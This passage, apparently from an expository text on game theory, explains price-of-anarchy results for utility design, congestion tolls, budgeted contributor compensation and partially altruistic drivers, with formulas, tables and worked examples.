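In one example, vehicles attack targets, and each vehicle succeeds with probability $p$. If $k$ vehicles attack a target worth $v$, the expected value is $v(1 - (1-p)^k)$ and each vehicle's marginal contribution is $v\,p(1-p)^{k-1}$. Using these marginal contributions as payoffs guarantees half the best total, and the optimised payoffs guarantee significantly more.

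The advantage depends on agents seeing each other's choices. In *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games*, Singh and Brown (2026) extend the linear program to agents who can observe only some of the others. In coverage problems like the one with the cameras, no utilities of this kind can guarantee more than half if any agent cannot see another. Marginal contributions still guarantee half if, in every pair, at least one agent can see the other. These guarantees apply only to pure equilibria, and some combinations of utilities and information have none.

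Linear programming can also improve tolls when there are finitely many drivers. In *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019), Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues compare the worst-case price of anarchy under several kinds of toll:

| Toll | Affine delays | Delays of degree up to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 268 |
| Marginal-cost | 3 | 391 |
| Best fixed toll, set road by road | 2.15 | 89 |
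| Best variable toll, set road by road | 2.01 | 55 |
| Earlier tolls using information about the whole network | 2 | 52 |

Marginal-cost tolls, which work perfectly for a continuous flow of traffic, have a worse guarantee here than no toll. They make the best outcome an equilibrium, but they can also create equilibria that are worse than any without tolls. The best tolls set road by road do nearly as well as those that require knowledge of the whole network.

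### Paying contributors from a fixed budget

A video platform can't program its contributors, and it usually doesn't know what their work costs them. Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that has a budget $B$ and wants to attract a valuable set of contributors. If the set $S$ takes part, its value is $v(S)$, and contributor $i$ receives

$$B \cdot \frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)},$$

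where $S \setminus \{i\}$ is the set without $i$. Contributors join if the payment exceeds their private cost $c_i$, and the platform never has to ask what that cost is. With diminishing returns, the payments never exceed the budget.

The guarantee compares an equilibrium with the best set whose total cost fits the budget. Let $\lambda$ be the largest individual cost as a share of the budget, and assume it is below 1. If contributor $i$ stays out in equilibrium, the payment for joining must be no more than $c_i$, which rearranges to

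$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \le \frac{c_i/B}{1 - c_i/B}\, v(S) \le \frac{c_i/B}{1 - \lambda}\, v(S).$$

The costs in the best set add up to at most $B$. With diminishing returns, adding all its missing members to $S$ would therefore add at most $v(S)/(1-\lambda)$. The best value is then at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right) v(S) = \frac{2-\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, v(S).$$

Every pure equilibrium achieves at least 49.7% of the best value if no contributor costs more than 1% of the budget, but the guarantee falls to a third if one costs half the budget.

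Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that a pure equilibrium always exists, although finding one can be computationally hard. No deterministic rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half. A seemingly fairer rule, the *Shapley value*, pays each contributor their average marginal contribution over all possible joining orders, but it can leave the game with no pure equilibrium.

### Would less selfish players be enough?

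An alternative to changing the rules is for players to care about each other. If every driver counted the delays they cause others as their own, they would behave as if they were paying marginal-cost tolls, and a continuous flow of traffic would reach the optimum. The optimum is no longer guaranteed when only some drivers do so.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, gives an example with three parallel roads. Half the drivers are altruists, who can't use road 3:

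| | Travel time in hours | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 2 | everyone |
| Road 2 | $2x$ | everyone |
| Road 3 | 1 | selfish drivers only |

If the altruists acted selfishly, they could all take road 2 while the others took road 3, and every trip would last an hour. But the selfish drivers might take road 2 instead, since it is just as quick for them as road 3. An altruist who joined them there would spend an hour on the road and add a total of an hour to other people's trips. Road 1 takes 2 hours but delays nobody, so an altruist on road 1 has no reason to switch. With the altruists on road 1, the average trip takes 1.5 hours.

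The example relies on ties, since the selfish drivers could equally well have chosen road 3. A small change in travel times removes the ties. If road 1 takes 1.99 hours and road 3 takes 1.01, the bad equilibrium is the only one, and the average trip is still about 48% longer than if everyone were selfish.

Brown proves that 1.5 is the worst possible ratio for series-parallel networks with affine delays. This is higher than 4/3, the worst possible ratio of an all-selfish equilibrium to the optimum. The harm is greatest when half the drivers are altruists, and at most 10% when a tenth are. The same results apply to a marginal-cost toll that some drivers ignore.

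Altruism can worsen the worst-case outcome in games with finitely many players, even when everyone is altruistic. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, consider players who each minimise their own cost plus $\alpha$ times everyone else's. In congestion games with affine costs, the worst-case ratio of total cost at equilibrium to the minimum possible total cost is $(5 + 4\alpha)/(2 + \alpha)$, which rises from 2.5 for selfish players ($\alpha = 0$) to 3 for complete altruists ($\alpha = 1$).

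Their example changes the three-player game from the previous section by doubling the cost of every B resource. Each player's cost is 3 if everyone makes the efficient choice and 9 if everyone makes the inefficient one. If player 1 alone switches from the inefficient choice, player 1's cost falls to 8, but player 3's rises from 9 to 10. A selfish player would switch. A complete altruist may stay because the total cost would not fall, although everyone would be much better off if all three switched.

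Altruism does improve the guarantee for the best equilibrium in these games. The upper bound on that equilibrium's cost falls from twice the optimum to the optimum itself as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Altruism also helps in simpler games where each player picks one resource from the same list. In those games, the worst pure equilibrium costs at most $4/(3 + \alpha)$ times the optimum, so every pure equilibrium is optimal when players are completely altruistic.

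Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, find conditions under which replacing selfish drivers with altruists never increases total travel time in a continuous flow of traffic:

- The network is series-parallel.
- Altruists and selfish drivers can use the same routes.
- They can use every route that the network contains.

Brown's three-road example violates the condition that both groups have the same routes. The last condition matters because forbidding a route can recreate Braess's paradox. Suppose a trip has two stages, each with a narrow and a wide road. If drivers may not take the wide road twice, the three remaining routes are the same as those in Braess's network after the new road opens. Hill and Brown give examples in which altruism increases congestion when either condition on routes fails. Real road networks are rarely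 series-parallel, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that a few considerate drivers, or a fleet of self-driving cars programmed to behave like them, would reduce a city's traffic.
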